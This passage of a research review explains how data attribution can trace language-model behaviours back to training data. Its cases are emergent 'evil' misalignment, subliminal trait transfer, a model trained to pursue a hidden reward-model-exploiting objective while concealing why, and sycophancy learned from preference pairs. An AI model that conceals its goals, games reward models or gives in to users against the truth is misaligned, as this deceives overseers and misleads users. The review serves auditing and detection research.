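Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets that mixed equal parts harmless and misaligned examples, such as bad medical advice and incorrect math solutions. Removing the examples with the highest concept scores reduced "evil" behavior more than removing those with the highest ordinary influence scores. In one case, the model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about slavery, conspiracy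 theories and crime.

The method is no faster than ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. A much simpler method took 57 seconds. It scores an example by v · a(z) and ignores gradients, so it measures how strongly the example expresses the concept, not how training on it would change the model. It often worked well, but it sometimes failed completely on the incorrect math solutions, which look nothing like evil behavior.

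The investigator has to name the concept and find its direction before scoring any examples. The ranking can show which examples strengthen "evil", but not whether "evil" is the best description of what the model learned. Scoring the same data for "careless" or "ignorant" might help, since those concepts could also explain bad medical advice. If all three concepts gave similar rankings, the investigator would still need a question that an evil assistant and a careless one would answer differently.

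### Numbers that carry a preference

Reading the top examples doesn't help if the relevant property isn't visible in them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" through data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, they told the teacher to love owls and had it write number sequences. A student trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls. The effect requires the two models to start from the same parameters.

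*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution could find the responsible numbers. For a student that had learned to prefer dogs, training on only the highest-scoring 30% of sequences reproduced the full effect, while training on low-scoring sequences had much less effect. The same method worked much worse for elephants. For one of the three models, whole-sequence scores were nearly useless for two of the three animals. Scores for individual tokens were more reliable, probably because only a few numbers in each sequence carried the preference.

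Even where attribution worked, the investigator would see only a list of numbers. For their queries, Weckbecker and colleagues used answers that named the target animal, so they already knew which preference to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing methods of preventing subliminal learning also require knowing the trait in advance. An investigator who didn't know the trait would have to ask the student about many subjects until something odd appeared in its answers.

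Subliminal learning may be uncommon in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It occurred only with LoRA, a popular method that uses less computing power by training a small set of added parameters. The effect also usually faded if the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the original prompt but only 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training.

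### Searching for a hidden objective

Training data can reveal much more when they describe the behavior in words. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal concerned reward models, which imitate human ratings and supply the reward during training. They first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher ratings if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why it did so.

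The 47 trained behaviors fit two candidate rules, "do these 47 things" and "do whatever reward models rate highly". Only the second rule predicts that the model would also exploit the other five errors, which it wasn't trained on. It did exploit them, along with new errors it read about in a prompt, so the second rule described it better. Before it was trained on the 47 errors, the model knew about all 52 but exploited them no more than the original model did. The documents therefore explain what the model knew, but they don't explain by themselves what it was trying to do.

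Three teams had the model's parameters and a sample of its training data, in which one document in 10,000 was about the invented errors. The fourth team could only prompt the model.

| Team | What led to the discovery | Hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Odd behavior, then features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Prefilled answers, then keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
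| 4 | No discovery | More than 14 | More than 70 |

To prefill an answer, the investigator writes its opening words and the model continues from there. Team 3 began answers with a supposedly private note about what not to mention, and some continuations referred to reward models. Searching the data for that phrase would have revealed the documents immediately, but the team happened to find them moments earlier by searching for an invented person's name.

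No team calculated influence scores, but Marks and colleagues point out that inspecting features resembles attribution in two steps, from the behavior to a feature and from the feature to the training text that activates it most. They later found that an ordinary semantic search using Team 1's own prompt would also have found one of the documents, ranked 20th among 4.5 million pieces of text. Searches based on examples of the odd behavior usually failed, whereas inspecting features often still worked.

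The documents were useful because they stated the errors openly, though the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the task unrealistically easy. Without the data, the fourth team could not rule out that someone had trained each odd behavior directly. A team with the data could check that demonstrations of some behaviors were missing, which counts against that explanation. A list of top examples could not show that they were missing.

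### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Marks and colleagues expected some of their techniques to work less well when a behavior comes from many weak influences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found such a case in the published training data for OLMo 3. When a user objected to a correct answer, the model gave it up 12% of the time before a stage of training on about 260,000 pairs of responses, and 32% of the time afterward. This stage trains the model to favor the preferred response in each pair.

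Almost nothing in those pairs looked like the behavior. Only 4% were conversations with more than one exchange, and a user corrected a fact in just 11. None of those 11 showed the model wrongly giving in.

The researchers then tried an attribution method that compares two directions in the model's internal activity. One is the average change during this stage of training, measured on answers to the test questions. The other is the difference between the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair. Removing the 60,000 pairs where these directions matched best did not reduce sycophancy. In an earlier study, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%.

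The data was too redundant for such filtering to work. A random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the 200,000 that remained could easily produce it too. The copied training case has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

The way the developers had made the data offered a better explanation. In about half the pairs, a large model had written the preferred response and a small model the rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on those pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on them with the preferred and rejected labels swapped gave 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. A list of influential pairs would not reveal this pattern unless it also recorded which model had written each response.

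Reading the pairs could even have been misleading. "Agree with the user" and "tell the truth" lead to the same response when the user is right, so only cases where the user is wrong can distinguish the two rules. In pairs where only one response accepted a user's false premise, that response was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Someone who had found and read these pairs would have expected training to make the model less sycophantic.
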